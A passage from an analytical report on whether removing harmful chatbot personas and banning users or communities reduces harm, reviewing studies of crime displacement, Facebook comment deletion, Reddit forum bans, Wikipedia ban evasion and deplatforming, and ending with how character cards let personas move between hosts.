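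These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much of the crime moved, so none of them is an estimate of d. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that 13 of Guerette and Bowers's evaluations allowed a comparison between the crime that moved to nearby places and the crime prevented. On average, the interventions prevented more crime than they moved nearby.

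Braga and colleagues also found that crime tended to fall near the policed areas. They pooled 22 tests and estimated a 24.1% fall relative to areas near the control sites. They seem to have read a ratio of 1.241 directly as a percentage. The same ratio gives a fall of about 19%, which is still substantial, under the conversion used in *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024). Abt and colleagues examined 17 systematic reviews and concluded that place-focused interventions don't substantially displace crime nearby. Some of those reviews overlap, so they amount to fewer than 17 independent confirmations, but there is strong evidence that crime doesn't always just move.

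The evidence on displacement is weaker for the kinds that matter most for personas. Nearly half of Guerette and Bowers's checks were for movement to another place, and evaluators can miss crime that moves somewhere they have no data. They can miss a persona's users who leave for another host for much the same reason. CREST found only one study in which new offenders took over, which is the kind of displacement closest to a persona being replaced. In that study, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security.

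CREST also notes that studies seldom compare the harm an intervention causes with the harm it prevents, so there is little evidence for estimating s. A host should not assume that d is close to 1, but it can't determine from criminology whether d × s is below 1.

Criminologists think so much crime doesn't move because moving takes effort. Offenders prefer places and methods they already know, and many won't bother to learn new ones. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a crackdown on street prostitution in London after which many of the women gave up the trade and few seem to have moved elsewhere. A chatbot user who wants a similar persona may only have to open another site, so d could well be higher for personas than for street crime.

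### What the model leaves out

The formula describes the long run, but a persona can do a lot of damage before its first takedown. In the invented example, people have 20,000 chats with it in the first 20 days. At 240 chats a day, the returning persona would take almost three months to reach that total. For a persona that encourages suicide, the delay before the first takedown could matter more than anything that happens later.

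The model also counts every chat as equally harmful, whether a thousand curious people have one each or a few isolated teenagers spend every evening with the same character. Truong and colleagues counted views separately from the number of different people who saw illegal content, and a host could do the same with chats, though this wouldn't identify a user for whom a single conversation is dangerous.

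A low r may be weak evidence that a takedown reduced harm, because the users who follow a persona back may be the ones most attached to it. Vu and colleagues suspected something similar with the attack services, whose remaining customers seemed fewer but more committed. If the 30% who return include everyone at serious risk, exposure falls by 76% but injuries may hardly fall.

Most attempts to measure whether takedowns reduce harm leave out private personas. If a creator switches a public persona to private, an outside researcher would record it as gone, although the creator can still chat with it. Only the host could count those chats.

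Finally, the model counts every lost chat as a benefit, although many people chat with borderline personas harmlessly and would miss them. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulated a surge of harmful content on a social platform and compared responses. Most strategies suppressed the surge but also sharply reduced use of the platform, which largely failed to recover. A feedback rule that kept adjusting the strength of moderation as conditions changed performed best. It allowed slightly more harm but preserved much more activity. This is only a simulation, and the ranking depends on how its designers weighed harm against activity, but a host deciding whether to delete a persona has to make the same kind of judgment.

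Suppose only 5% of the 760 lost chats would have harmed anyone. The takedown then prevents 38 harmful chats a day and 722 harmless ones. That trade is easy to accept if the persona encourages self-harm, but probably not if it plays a jealous husband out of a romance novel.

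## What people do after a removal or an account ban

The exposure formula assumes that a deleted persona comes back, which often depends on its creator. After a takedown, the creator might publish another persona or take the warning seriously. No published study appears to have recorded how many creators do each. But researchers have tracked social media users in a similar position, who had one comment or post removed and kept their accounts.

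### After losing one comment

The best evidence comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million public comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rule against threats and incitement to violence. Facebook hid comments above a certain score from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments above a higher score and warned their authors.

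Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments just below the score at which comments were deleted with comments just above it. Two such comments are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what the commenters did next is probably due to the deletion. Comparing everyone who lost a comment with everyone else would be misleading, because people who lost a comment are probably more aggressive to begin with.

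The score didn't settle every case, because Facebook also deleted some lower-scoring comments that users had reported and spared some higher-scoring ones. To correct for this, the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. Suppose that crossing the line made deletion 50 percentage points more likely, and that later violations fell by 0.06 per person. The effect of a deletion would then be 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 violations. (These numbers are invented. Statisticians call the method a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.)

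| Average change per person after a deletion | Over 7 days | Over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| First offenders: comments Facebook later hid or deleted | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| First offenders: comments and posts written | −4.6 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Repeat offenders: comments Facebook later hid or deleted | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Repeat offenders: comments and posts written | −3.4 (not significant) | −9.8 (not significant) |

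First offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Having a comment deleted roughly halved that number and made people write about a third less in the first week. After four weeks they were writing about as much as before, but Facebook was still acting against fewer of their comments. This is encouraging, because if the punishment had worked only by driving people away, they would also have been writing less. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, responded about as strongly.

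Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. One likely reason is that Facebook warned people only when it deleted their comments, so someone whose comment was hidden may never have found out. If so, a host that removes a persona without telling its creator might lose much of the benefit.

The effect on creators could be smaller than these figures suggest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure the effect of deleting comments only near the deletion threshold, where comments are borderline. Their results don't show how someone reacts to losing a blatant threat, let alone a persona that obviously promotes self-harm. People also write many comments in seconds and in anger, whereas a creator has to think of a character and fill in a form. And the number of comments Facebook caught may have fallen partly because some people learned to word their threats more carefully.

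Deletion also seemed to calm other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 comments or fewer, it prevented about 0.95 later violations per thread, compared with an average of 1.5 in similar threads just below the deletion threshold. The drop was nearly as large when the researchers left out the original author's comments. Chats with a persona are private, so removing one can't calm a public argument.

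A trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor gives little reason to count on takedowns discouraging other creators by leaving them fewer harmful personas to copy. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, filtered offensive posts out of the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen half of 100,000 users. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts than the other half but did not write detectably fewer themselves. Few people write offensive posts, so the trial could have missed a change among those who do.

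### Whether the removal causes the improvement

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Its volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. Commenters broke the rules more and more often until a moderator removed one of their comments, and less often afterwards. Someone who has just written their angriest comment would probably have calmed down anyway, so the paper tries to separate that effect from the effect of the removal.

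Srinivasan and colleagues used delays in moderation to study the effect of removing a comment. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some authors kept commenting before the removal. Suppose Anna and Ben each break a rule at noon, and the moderators remove Anna's comment at three o'clock and Ben's at four. If both comment again at half past three, they have had the same time to cool down, but only Anna has had a comment removed. In cases like this, the researchers compared how each author's behaviour changed around the time of the first removal.

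The researchers studied 1,139 matched pairs of people who kept commenting in the same thread and 775 pairs who commented elsewhere on the forum. In both groups, having a comment removed made people less likely to break a rule in their next one. The researchers found no convincing evidence that removals also made people swear less, argue more persuasively or put more effort into their comments.

This method covers only one comment after the removal, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. It also leaves out anyone who stopped commenting, and people who had a comment removed left the forum somewhat more often than others. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have switched to new accounts, which they didn't try to trace. A study of persona creators would have the same problem, because someone who moved to a second account would appear to have stopped.

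### Who benefits from an explanation

Removals may work partly because many people didn't know the rule. In a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed a few hours earlier, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019) found that 37% didn't understand the reason, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. Users who were given an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

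Meta, which owns Facebook, lets people clear a first strike, a mark on their account for a violation, by completing a short exercise about the rule they broke (*Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, 2025). Nearly half of the Facebook users who answered its survey said they hadn't known the rule. They answered while getting a strike removed, so some may have falsely claimed ignorance. Meta doesn't report how many of them broke a rule again.

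Explanations also seem to reduce later violations. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined 32 million Reddit posts for *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that people who received an explanation were less likely to have posts removed in future. They also found that explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots, so a persona host could probably automate them.

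Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu reached a similar conclusion in a newer study, described in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). They followed about 10,000 Reddit users across 40 communities. Users whose posts had been removed tended to break fewer rules afterwards, especially if they had been told why. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. Neither study was an experiment, and communities whose moderators explain removals may differ in other ways.

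Explaining a removal should help a creator who didn't realise that a romance persona had crossed a line, but it is less likely to help someone who knowingly publishes a persona of a murdered child to mock the family. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, found some evidence for this difference in 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They scored each user from 0 to 1 on resistance (continuing to lose posts), self-censorship (posting much less) and compliance (doing neither).

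| Reason for removal | Compliance | Self-censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting or structure | 0.878 | 0.081 |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.765 | 0.145 |

Users who had posted harmful or illegal content had the highest average resistance score of any group, at 0.097. In this group, long explanations were associated with more resistance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that platforms shouldn't expect better-written messages to reform these users.

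The scores aren't percentages of people. Even a user whose posting rate hadn't changed would get a self-censorship score of about 0.065 under the study's formula. The typical user in every group had almost no resistance, so a minority of users accounts for the averages. Only about 131,000 of the 11.8 million events, or 1.1%, concerned harmful or illegal content. Nearly half concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of reputation points, so even a large study of moderation can contain little about serious harm.

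### How many people break the rules again

Platforms rarely publish figures on repeat offending, but Meta published one when it announced more lenient penalties for minor violations. According to *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023), nearly 80% of users with a low number of strikes don't violate Meta's policies again in the next 60 days. Meta therefore decided to begin most account restrictions at the seventh strike, after several warnings. It kept immediate penalties for the most serious violations, including child exploitation, terrorism and the promotion of suicide, so the announcement doesn't support a persona host giving repeated warnings for those.

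The 80% figure has no comparison group, and Bickert doesn't define "a low number". The figure also depends on how many violations Facebook catches. If every one of these users broke a rule exactly once more within 60 days, and Facebook caught a fifth of those violations, about 80% would still appear to have stopped.

Detection can be this poor, at least for some kinds of content. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted them. Facebook may catch a much larger share of violations across all its rules, but Facebook's 80% figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share of users who stopped. A persona host that missed most harmful personas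 would also record very few repeat offenders.

Wikipedia's records are public, so researchers can calculate a recidivism rate independently. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block, for offences such as personal attacks, harassment or repeatedly undoing other people's edits. Each had been active for at least a month. Within a week, 15.4% were blocked again for breaking the rules, and within six months 38.5% were. The paper's introduction gives 18% for six months, which conflicts with its detailed results. The median time to reoffend, among those who did, was 32 days, so a study that stopped after a month would miss about half of them.

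Another 30% of the editors left within six months. Editors given longer blocks were more likely to leave but no less likely to reoffend. Of those blocked for more than a day, 30% left within a month, compared with 24% of those blocked for a day or less. Wikipedia considers departures a loss because it needs editors. A persona host might be glad to lose a creator who publishes only personas of mass killers, so a longer suspension could be worthwhile even if it reformed no one.

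Editors who apologised, or whose blocks the moderators later shortened, were less likely to reoffend. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people obey rules more readily when they think the moderators are fair. But moderators may also have been good at recognising who was sincere, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

These editors could return to their old accounts when the block ended. After a permanent ban, someone who wants to continue has to open a new account, so a recidivism rate based on old accounts would not count them.

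### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

The first large study of ban evasion, *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022), also used Wikipedia. It started with the site's records of sockpuppets, which are multiple accounts that one person secretly controls. Moderators had identified 19,395 groups of such accounts, and merging the groups that overlapped left 18,707.

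Within each group, Niverthi and colleagues paired a banned account with the next account the same person opened, provided no other ban in the group fell between the ban and the opening. Suppose an editor loses account A on 1 March, opens B on 6 March, loses B on 10 March and opens C on 12 March. A and B form one pair, and B and C form another. The researchers found 32,661 pairs but kept only the first in each group, so that the most persistent people would not dominate the results. This left 8,551 pairs.

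The median gap between the ban and the new account was 4 days and 20 hours. The new account lasted a median of 3.5 days before Wikipedia banned it too, compared with 18 days for the old one. The typical new account made fewer edits in total, 6 instead of 15, but more per day.

Moderators usually caught returning users faster the second time, perhaps because they already knew what to look for. But 2,718 of the new accounts (31.8%) lasted longer than the old ones. The people behind these accounts tended to write less aggressively and choose less recognisable usernames, although they went back to the same pages more than other returning users did. If persona creators behave similarly, a returning creator's choice of subjects may identify them better than the new account's name.

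People who evaded bans were unusually committed from the start. The median account among the other banned accounts lasted four hours and made three edits. A creator with 20 personas and a following may therefore be more likely to return than someone who published one offensive persona as a joke, though nobody has tested this on a chatbot host.

### Why these pairs give no recidivism rate

Calculating a recidivism rate would require knowing how many people Wikipedia banned and how many came back. The 8,551 pairs include only people who came back, broke the rules again and were caught. They leave out anyone who gave up, anyone who returned and behaved well, and anyone whose new account the moderators never recognised.

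The last group could be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit statistics indicating that moderators there identify only about 10% of ban evaders. If Wikipedia's moderators did no better, most returns would be missing from the data.

The study's records of other banned accounts don't give the share of banned people who returned. The researchers filtered 1,354,956 records down to 55,027 comparison accounts, which they chose to train a prediction model, not to count everyone who could have evaded a ban. Neither of the rates these numbers produce is therefore the share who returned: dividing the 8,551 evaders by the original number of records gives 0.6%, and dividing them by the combined total of evaders and comparison accounts gives 13%.

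The medians can still illustrate the share of time live in the exposure formula, L / (L + G). With L = 3.5 days for the new account and a gap G of 4.8 days,

**3.5 / (3.5 + 4.8) = 0.42**

A persona that followed this pattern would be live about 42% of the time. If every later account lasted 18 days, as the first did, the figure would be 79%, so the result depends heavily on whether moderators act faster after the first ban.

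Neither number is a forecast for personas. The formula needs long-run averages, and a few very long gaps probably make the average gap much longer than the median (the standard deviation was 255 days). The data leave out accounts that moderators never caught, which makes L too short. The pairs come from records of people with several accounts, so some people may have had another account running during the gap and been absent for less time than G suggests, or not at all. Unlike a new Wikipedia account, a persona may also take time to regain its audience, or never regain it.

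### Predicting and recognising a return

Niverthi and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict or detect ban evasion at three times. For most tests, they report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen evader higher than a randomly chosen non-evader. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

| When | What the model had to do | Result |
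|---|---|---|
| At the first ban | Predict whether the person would return with a new account | AUC 0.78 |
| After three edits by a new account | Tell a returning person from an ordinary newcomer | AUC 0.85 |
| When moderators catch the new account | Tell a returning person from another rule-breaker | AUC 0.90 |
| When moderators catch the new account | Find the person's old account among about 50 | MRR 0.97 |

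The model ranks the possible old accounts from most to least likely, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how near the top the right one appears. Each ranking scores 1 if the right account comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores. The model's MRR was 0.97, so it nearly always put the right account first, and had it in the top five 99.2% of the time.

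These are good results, but a host would face a harder problem. The list was short and always included the right old account. A large host might have to search hundreds of thousands of banned accounts without knowing whether any belonged to the new creator. The test on newcomers also gave the model a particular banned account to compare each newcomer with.

A model with an AUC of 0.85 can also produce many false alarms when evaders are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 new creators are returning after a ban, such a model might catch 80 of them while wrongly flagging about 27% of the others, or nearly 2,700 people. Only about 3% of the flagged creators would be evaders. Niverthi and colleagues warn moderators not to punish people on suspicion alone.

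The models relied mainly on what people had edited and how they wrote. Models using only dates and times did no better than guessing in the first two tests. On a persona host, the equivalent information would be the subjects and wording of a creator's personas. This may be scarce, since most personas in Lee and Joseph's crawl had no long description.

At least one AI company, OpenAI, tries to recognise people it has banned, but it missed one who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). The company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. It discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then reported that account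 to the police. OpenAI promised to strengthen its detection, and by September it faced multiple lawsuits over the attack, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

The attacker used a general chatbot and was not a persona creator. The letter doesn't give the number of returning users OpenAI's system catches, so the case is evidence that such a system can miss a dangerous person, but not of how often it does.

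## What happens when a whole community or a prominent figure is banned

Platforms sometimes ban a whole community. Reddit, for example, consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, and when it closes one, it usually leaves the members' accounts open. Researchers can then track whether those members leave Reddit, calm down or carry on in other forums.

### Why these studies need a control group

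Comparing what members wrote elsewhere on the platform before and after a forum was banned is fairer than comparing everything they wrote. Nobody can write in the forum after the ban, so a comparison of all their comments would count the closure itself as an improvement in their behaviour.

Even that comparison can mislead. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for promoting hatred. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular ones for seven months before and after. These members wrote 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but comments also fell 28% among 16,937 people who had used none of the 15 forums. This is probably because the researchers had picked people who were active before the ban, and some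 people in any such group gradually leave.

The usual correction is called difference-in-differences:

**effect of the ban = (members after − members before) − (controls after − controls before)**

Here the ban's effect is a drop of about 4.5 percentage points, a seventh of the estimate from a simple before-and-after comparison.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban. Cima and colleagues took their control group from r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/worldnews, which are far larger and milder than the banned forums. They considered r/donaldtrump, which was closer in subject to one of the banned forums, but it was nearly empty before the ban and filled up afterwards. Members of a banned forum are likely to move to the same similar forums that would otherwise make good controls.

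### Reddit's 2015 bans

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where people posted pictures of fat people to ridicule them, and r/CoonTown, a forum for racist abuse of Black Americans. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum, 22,211 people from r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 from r/CoonTown. The researchers matched each member with someone who had a similar account age, reputation score and number of posts, and who used other forums popular with members.

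After the ban, 21.2% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, about twice the rate among their matches (10.5%). The difference was smaller for r/CoonTown, at 19.3% against 15.7%. Members who kept posting did so about as often as their matches, but used far fewer hate words than before. The gap in hate-word use between members and matches shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown.

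Those two figures probably overstate how much people changed. Chandrasekharan and colleagues seem to have counted members' posts across all of Reddit, including posts in the two forums before they closed. Someone who had used ten slurs a week in r/fatpeoplehate and one elsewhere would show a 91% fall after the ban just by carrying on as usual elsewhere.

This would still be a real reduction for Reddit, as long as members didn't take the slurs to other forums. The study looked at 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members had. It found no significant increase in hate words due to the ban, either from the new arrivals or the people already there.

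Members also tried to start again under similar names. Reddit banned some of these copycat forums, and others died out within a few weeks. In the exposure formula, Reddit kept L short, so the copies had little time to attract the old audience.

### Reddit's 2020 mass ban

The results in 2020 were less dramatic. Cima and colleagues found that 15.6% of regular members wrote nothing on Reddit in the seven months after the ban, compared with 1.8% of the control group. They also used software to score every comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how rude or abusive it was. The people who left had been slightly more toxic than those who stayed. Among those who stayed, average toxicity fell by 4.1% relative to the controls, which is only 0.006 on the scale. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis without a control group, reported a fall of 6.6%. It used medians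 instead of means, so the gap between the two results doesn't show how much difference the controls made.

The toxicity scores of about 5% of the remaining members rose by more than 0.1. The later paper describes this as an increase of over 70%, but that percentage is relative to the group's average score of about 0.14, not each member's own earlier score. A member who went from 0.40 to 0.51 would therefore count, even though their score rose by only about a quarter, while one whose score quadrupled from 0.03 to 0.12 would not.

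Still, at least part of this looks like a reaction to the ban. Only around 0.2% of users in the control forums had changes in toxicity of more than 0.25 in either direction. Such changes were more common in most of the banned forums, and in 11 of the 15 the rises outweighed the falls. But the members who became more toxic mostly didn't write more. Of those who stayed, only 16% became both more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active.

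Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, studied the same ban on a much larger scale, using about two billion comments. They identified 112 of the banned forums and 189,000 people who had commented in at least one of them early that year. They found no sign that these people left Reddit more often than other users. The most committed members commented more on the rest of the site after the ban. The increase is about 5% in the paper's results and 10% in its introduction, and members of left-wing forums accounted for it.

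The 189,000 users also used about 20% fewer slurs outside the banned forums than they otherwise would have. The drop remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared people commenting under the same post, so users hadn't simply moved to politer discussions. The researchers suggest that people had picked up habits of speech in the banned forums and used them elsewhere on the site. Heavy users should then have changed more than occasional visitors, but the drop was about the same for both. The slur list would also miss any new insults that members invented.

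| Ban | Members who stopped posting on Reddit | Controls who stopped | Members who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate, 2015 | 21.2% | 10.5% | Hate words down 91% |
| r/CoonTown, 2015 | 19.3% | 15.7% | Hate words down 81% |
| 2020 ban, Cima and colleagues | 15.6% | 1.8% | Toxicity down 4.1% |
| 2020 ban, Di Lizia and Shevchenko | No visible difference | No visible difference | Slurs down about 20% |

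The figures in the last column measure different things. Toxicity software gives a high score to a comment that calls a politician an imbecile, which isn't hate speech, so slurs can fall a lot while toxicity falls only a little. The 2015 figures seem to include the closed forums, while the 2020 figures leave them out.

The studies probably disagree about departures because they counted different people. Cima and colleagues followed people who had commented in a banned forum every month for four months. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included anyone who had commented even once in three months, and someone who commented only once has little reason to quit Reddit when that forum closes. Their comparison group also contained many casual users, who often stop posting anyway. So I think the ban did drive away some regulars, as the 2015 bans had, but the larger study's averages don't show it.

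### How much the results vary between forums

*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 25 moderation measures that took effect on Reddit between 2015 and 2023, makes it easier to compare bans. It contains 38.7 million messages from 339,125 users, covering the three months before and after each measure. These totals somewhat overstate the evidence on bans, since about 274,000 of the users come from ordinary post removals on a single question-and-answer forum. Fifteen of the entries are bans with counts of members' activity elsewhere on Reddit, and these cover about 25,000 people.

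In the median ban, 19% of the members who had been commenting elsewhere on Reddit stopped. The share varied widely, as these five bans show.

| Banned forum | Members commenting elsewhere on Reddit | Their comments there |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (left-wing politics), 2020 | −6% | +1% |
| r/The_Donald (supporters of Donald Trump), 2020 | −18% | −28% |
| r/Incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate), 2017 | −21% | −33% |
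| A forum about suicide, 2018 | −31% | −63% |
| A forum about illegal online markets, 2018 | −48% | −86% |

The r/ChapoTrapHouse figures fit Di Lizia and Shevchenko's finding that left-wing members stayed and kept talking. People interested in illegal markets may have kept separate accounts for that purpose and had no use for them after the ban. The figures for the suicide forum are the hardest to interpret, because someone who disappears from Reddit could have found help or moved to a worse forum.

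The dataset has no control groups, so it can't show how many of these people would have stopped without a ban. It is better evidence that bans vary in their effects than of the effect of any single ban.

Two other entries cover people who moved to Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and kept their usernames. The 991 who came from r/fatpeoplehate wrote 65% fewer comments in their new forum than in the old one. The 533 who came from r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, wrote 71% fewer. So even people committed enough to follow their community to another site took part much less there.

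### Forums that move to their own websites

The leaders of r/The_Donald and r/Incels set up independent websites and asked members to move there. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) used more than six million posts to compare the four months before each move with the four months after. For r/The_Donald, they dated the move from February 2020, when Reddit stopped most members from posting. Reddit did not officially ban the forum until June, so studies of that ban may have missed part of its effect on r/The_Donald.

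For each daily count, they fitted one straight line to the data before the move and another to the data after it. The table shows where the first line ended and the second began, calculated from the study's published coefficients.

| Daily count | Just before the move | Just after | 120 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald: people posting | 7,600 | 2,800 | 4,900 |
| r/The_Donald: posts | 26,700 | 12,200 | 27,800 |
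| r/Incels: people posting | 960 | 180 | 290 |
| r/Incels: posts | 4,800 | 2,200 | 4,700 |

Both communities lost most of their active members at once and had regained only some of them four months later. The number of posts also fell by more than half, but it recovered. The totals for r/Incels are striking: 18,088 people had written about 358,000 posts in the four months before the ban, and 2,270 people wrote about 411,000 on the new site in the four months after. The paper concludes that the measures significantly reduced posting, which is true of the days around the move but not of the whole period for r/Incels. (The recovery at r/The_Donald's new site coincided with the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and before then its posting hadn't been growing.)

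One worry is that a ban makes the remaining members more devoted. To check this, the researchers matched usernames between Reddit and the new sites, finding 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people typically posted 43% and 31% less than before, respectively. They had been unusually active on Reddit, so the new sites seem to have attracted the most active members rather than made members more active. However, the matched people were only about a fifth of the users on one new site and an eighth on the other. People who had changed their names or joined later could have behaved differently.

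After r/The_Donald moved, the toxic share of posts mentioning the community's usual targets, such as Democrats, rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Members the study could trace across the move also became more toxic, so the rise wasn't only due to a change in who was posting. It had mostly faded after four months in the community as a whole, but not clearly among the traced members. r/Incels showed no significant change. Neither comparison had a control group. Reddit's rules may also have kept some of the worst posts off r/The_Donald before the move, so members might have held the same views all along and just become freer to express them.

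Studies of other moves also give mixed results. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab, a loosely moderated alternative. Cima and colleagues cite a study in which politically polarised users were less toxic on Gettr, another alternative to Twitter, probably because they met fewer opponents there.

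Banning a forum that already has its own website is harder, because no single company can close it. In late 2022, several technology companies tried to force Kiwi Farms, the largest and longest-running harassment forum, off the internet. Vu and Hutchings (2023) report in *No Easy Way Out* that the forum had outages for several weeks but came back after the people leading the campaign lost interest. Its traffic, active users and posts ended up at about half their earlier level. Vu and Hutchings consider the campaign a failure because the forum and its abusive material survived. They think such campaigns are unlikely to work well unless someone can stop the people who maintain the site, for example by arresting them. Halving the forum's audience is still a considerable result if the goal is to reduce exposure.

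A community that has moved away can also continue to affect the platform it left. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) looked at members of three banned communities who kept using Reddit. Those who also posted on fringe sites behaved worse on Reddit than those who didn't. The paper attributes this to spillover from the fringe sites. But people who follow a banned forum to a fringe site may already have been more hostile, and a difference between the two groups doesn't show whether the hostility or the move came first. Either way, a platform that closes a forum without banning its members may keep some of the most troublesome ones.

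### Banning a prominent figure

When platforms ban someone famous, their followers can move almost anywhere, so counting posts on one or two sites isn't enough. In their study of influencers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead used Google searches for the banned person and views of their Wikipedia page. These measures reflect general interest wherever the person has gone, including among people who read but never post.

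The study covers 165 bans of 101 people, such as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. It compares each banned person with others whom platforms banned later. Twelve months after a ban, attention to the banned person was 63% lower than expected on Google (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%).

I suspect these estimates are somewhat too large. Platforms often ban people in the middle of a scandal, when everyone is searching for them, and public interest would fade over the next year anyway. The controls account for general trends, but they weren't necessarily in a scandal at the same time. The study also found that temporary bans reduced attention about as much as permanent ones did. Perhaps a short absence is enough to break people's habits, but fading scandals would produce the same result.

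Searches may also miss the most devoted followers, because someone who has already joined a banned person's private channel doesn't need to look them up. Search data is therefore good for detecting whether a ban keeps the general public away, but it shows little about what the remaining fans are reading.

Banning a whole platform may achieve less. The same paper cites research on Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. When Amazon stopped hosting it, its users, who already knew of similar platforms, didn't reduce their overall use of fringe platforms.

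### Did the bans work?

The bans mostly succeeded in keeping new people from coming across the harmful communities. According to the fitted trend lines, newcomers to r/The_Donald fell from about 215 a day to about 137 after the move, and newcomers to r/Incels fell from about 225 to about 10. A community that moves to an independent website loses access to Reddit's huge audience and has to find its own. The bans also had some effect on people who stayed on Reddit, and none of the studies found that other forums there became noticeably worse. Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that Reddit kept its users and their activity, so it had little commercial reason not to act.

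The main objection is that banned users just move elsewhere, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues raise it themselves. They write that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem", and that its bans probably hadn't made the internet any less hateful. The Voat figures suggest that they were too pessimistic about r/fatpeoplehate, since members who moved there wrote only about a third as much. But researchers can follow only people who move to public sites and keep their usernames. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose r/The_Donald and r/Incels partly because both had moved to public websites. If a community scattered into private chat groups, its members would appear to have stopped posting.

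A further objection concerns the people who remain. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether it is worth halving a community's posts if each user becomes 10% more toxic. If harm depends on the total amount of toxic material, the answer is clearly yes:

**0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55**

Harm falls by 45%, and toxicity would have to double to cancel the benefit. But this reduction would matter little if the ban pushed one remaining member towards an attack, and none of these studies measured injuries.

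The evidence that bans shrink harmful communities is much stronger than the evidence that they radicalise the members who remain. Several teams, using different methods on different sites, have found that audiences shrank after bans. The evidence of radicalisation comes mainly from one of the two forums that moved and from a small minority of the people affected by the 2020 ban. I therefore expect banning a hateful forum to do more good than harm in most cases, but this may not hold for deleted personas, which have users but no comparable membership.

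The results also support acting early, because a community can take only its existing members with it and finds it harder to recruit after leaving a large platform. r/Incels was growing quickly when Reddit closed it, so its founders would probably have had fewer members to bring to the new site if Reddit had banned it a few months earlier.

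## How personas and their users move between hosts

When r/The_Donald and r/Incels left Reddit, their leaders had to build websites and persuade members to join them there, and most members didn't follow. Moving a persona takes far less effort because several hosts let anyone download one as a character card, a small file that contains its personality and background and, in one common format, its picture.

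The user can then upload the card to another host or open it in a program such as SillyTavern. These programs don't include a language model, so the user connects one, either a company's model over the internet or an open-source model on their own computer. If the model runs on the user's computer, there is no host to filter the replies, check the user's age, receive complaints or remove the file. Nobody can count the chats either, so a persona that moved this way would seem to an outside researcher to have disappeared permanently.

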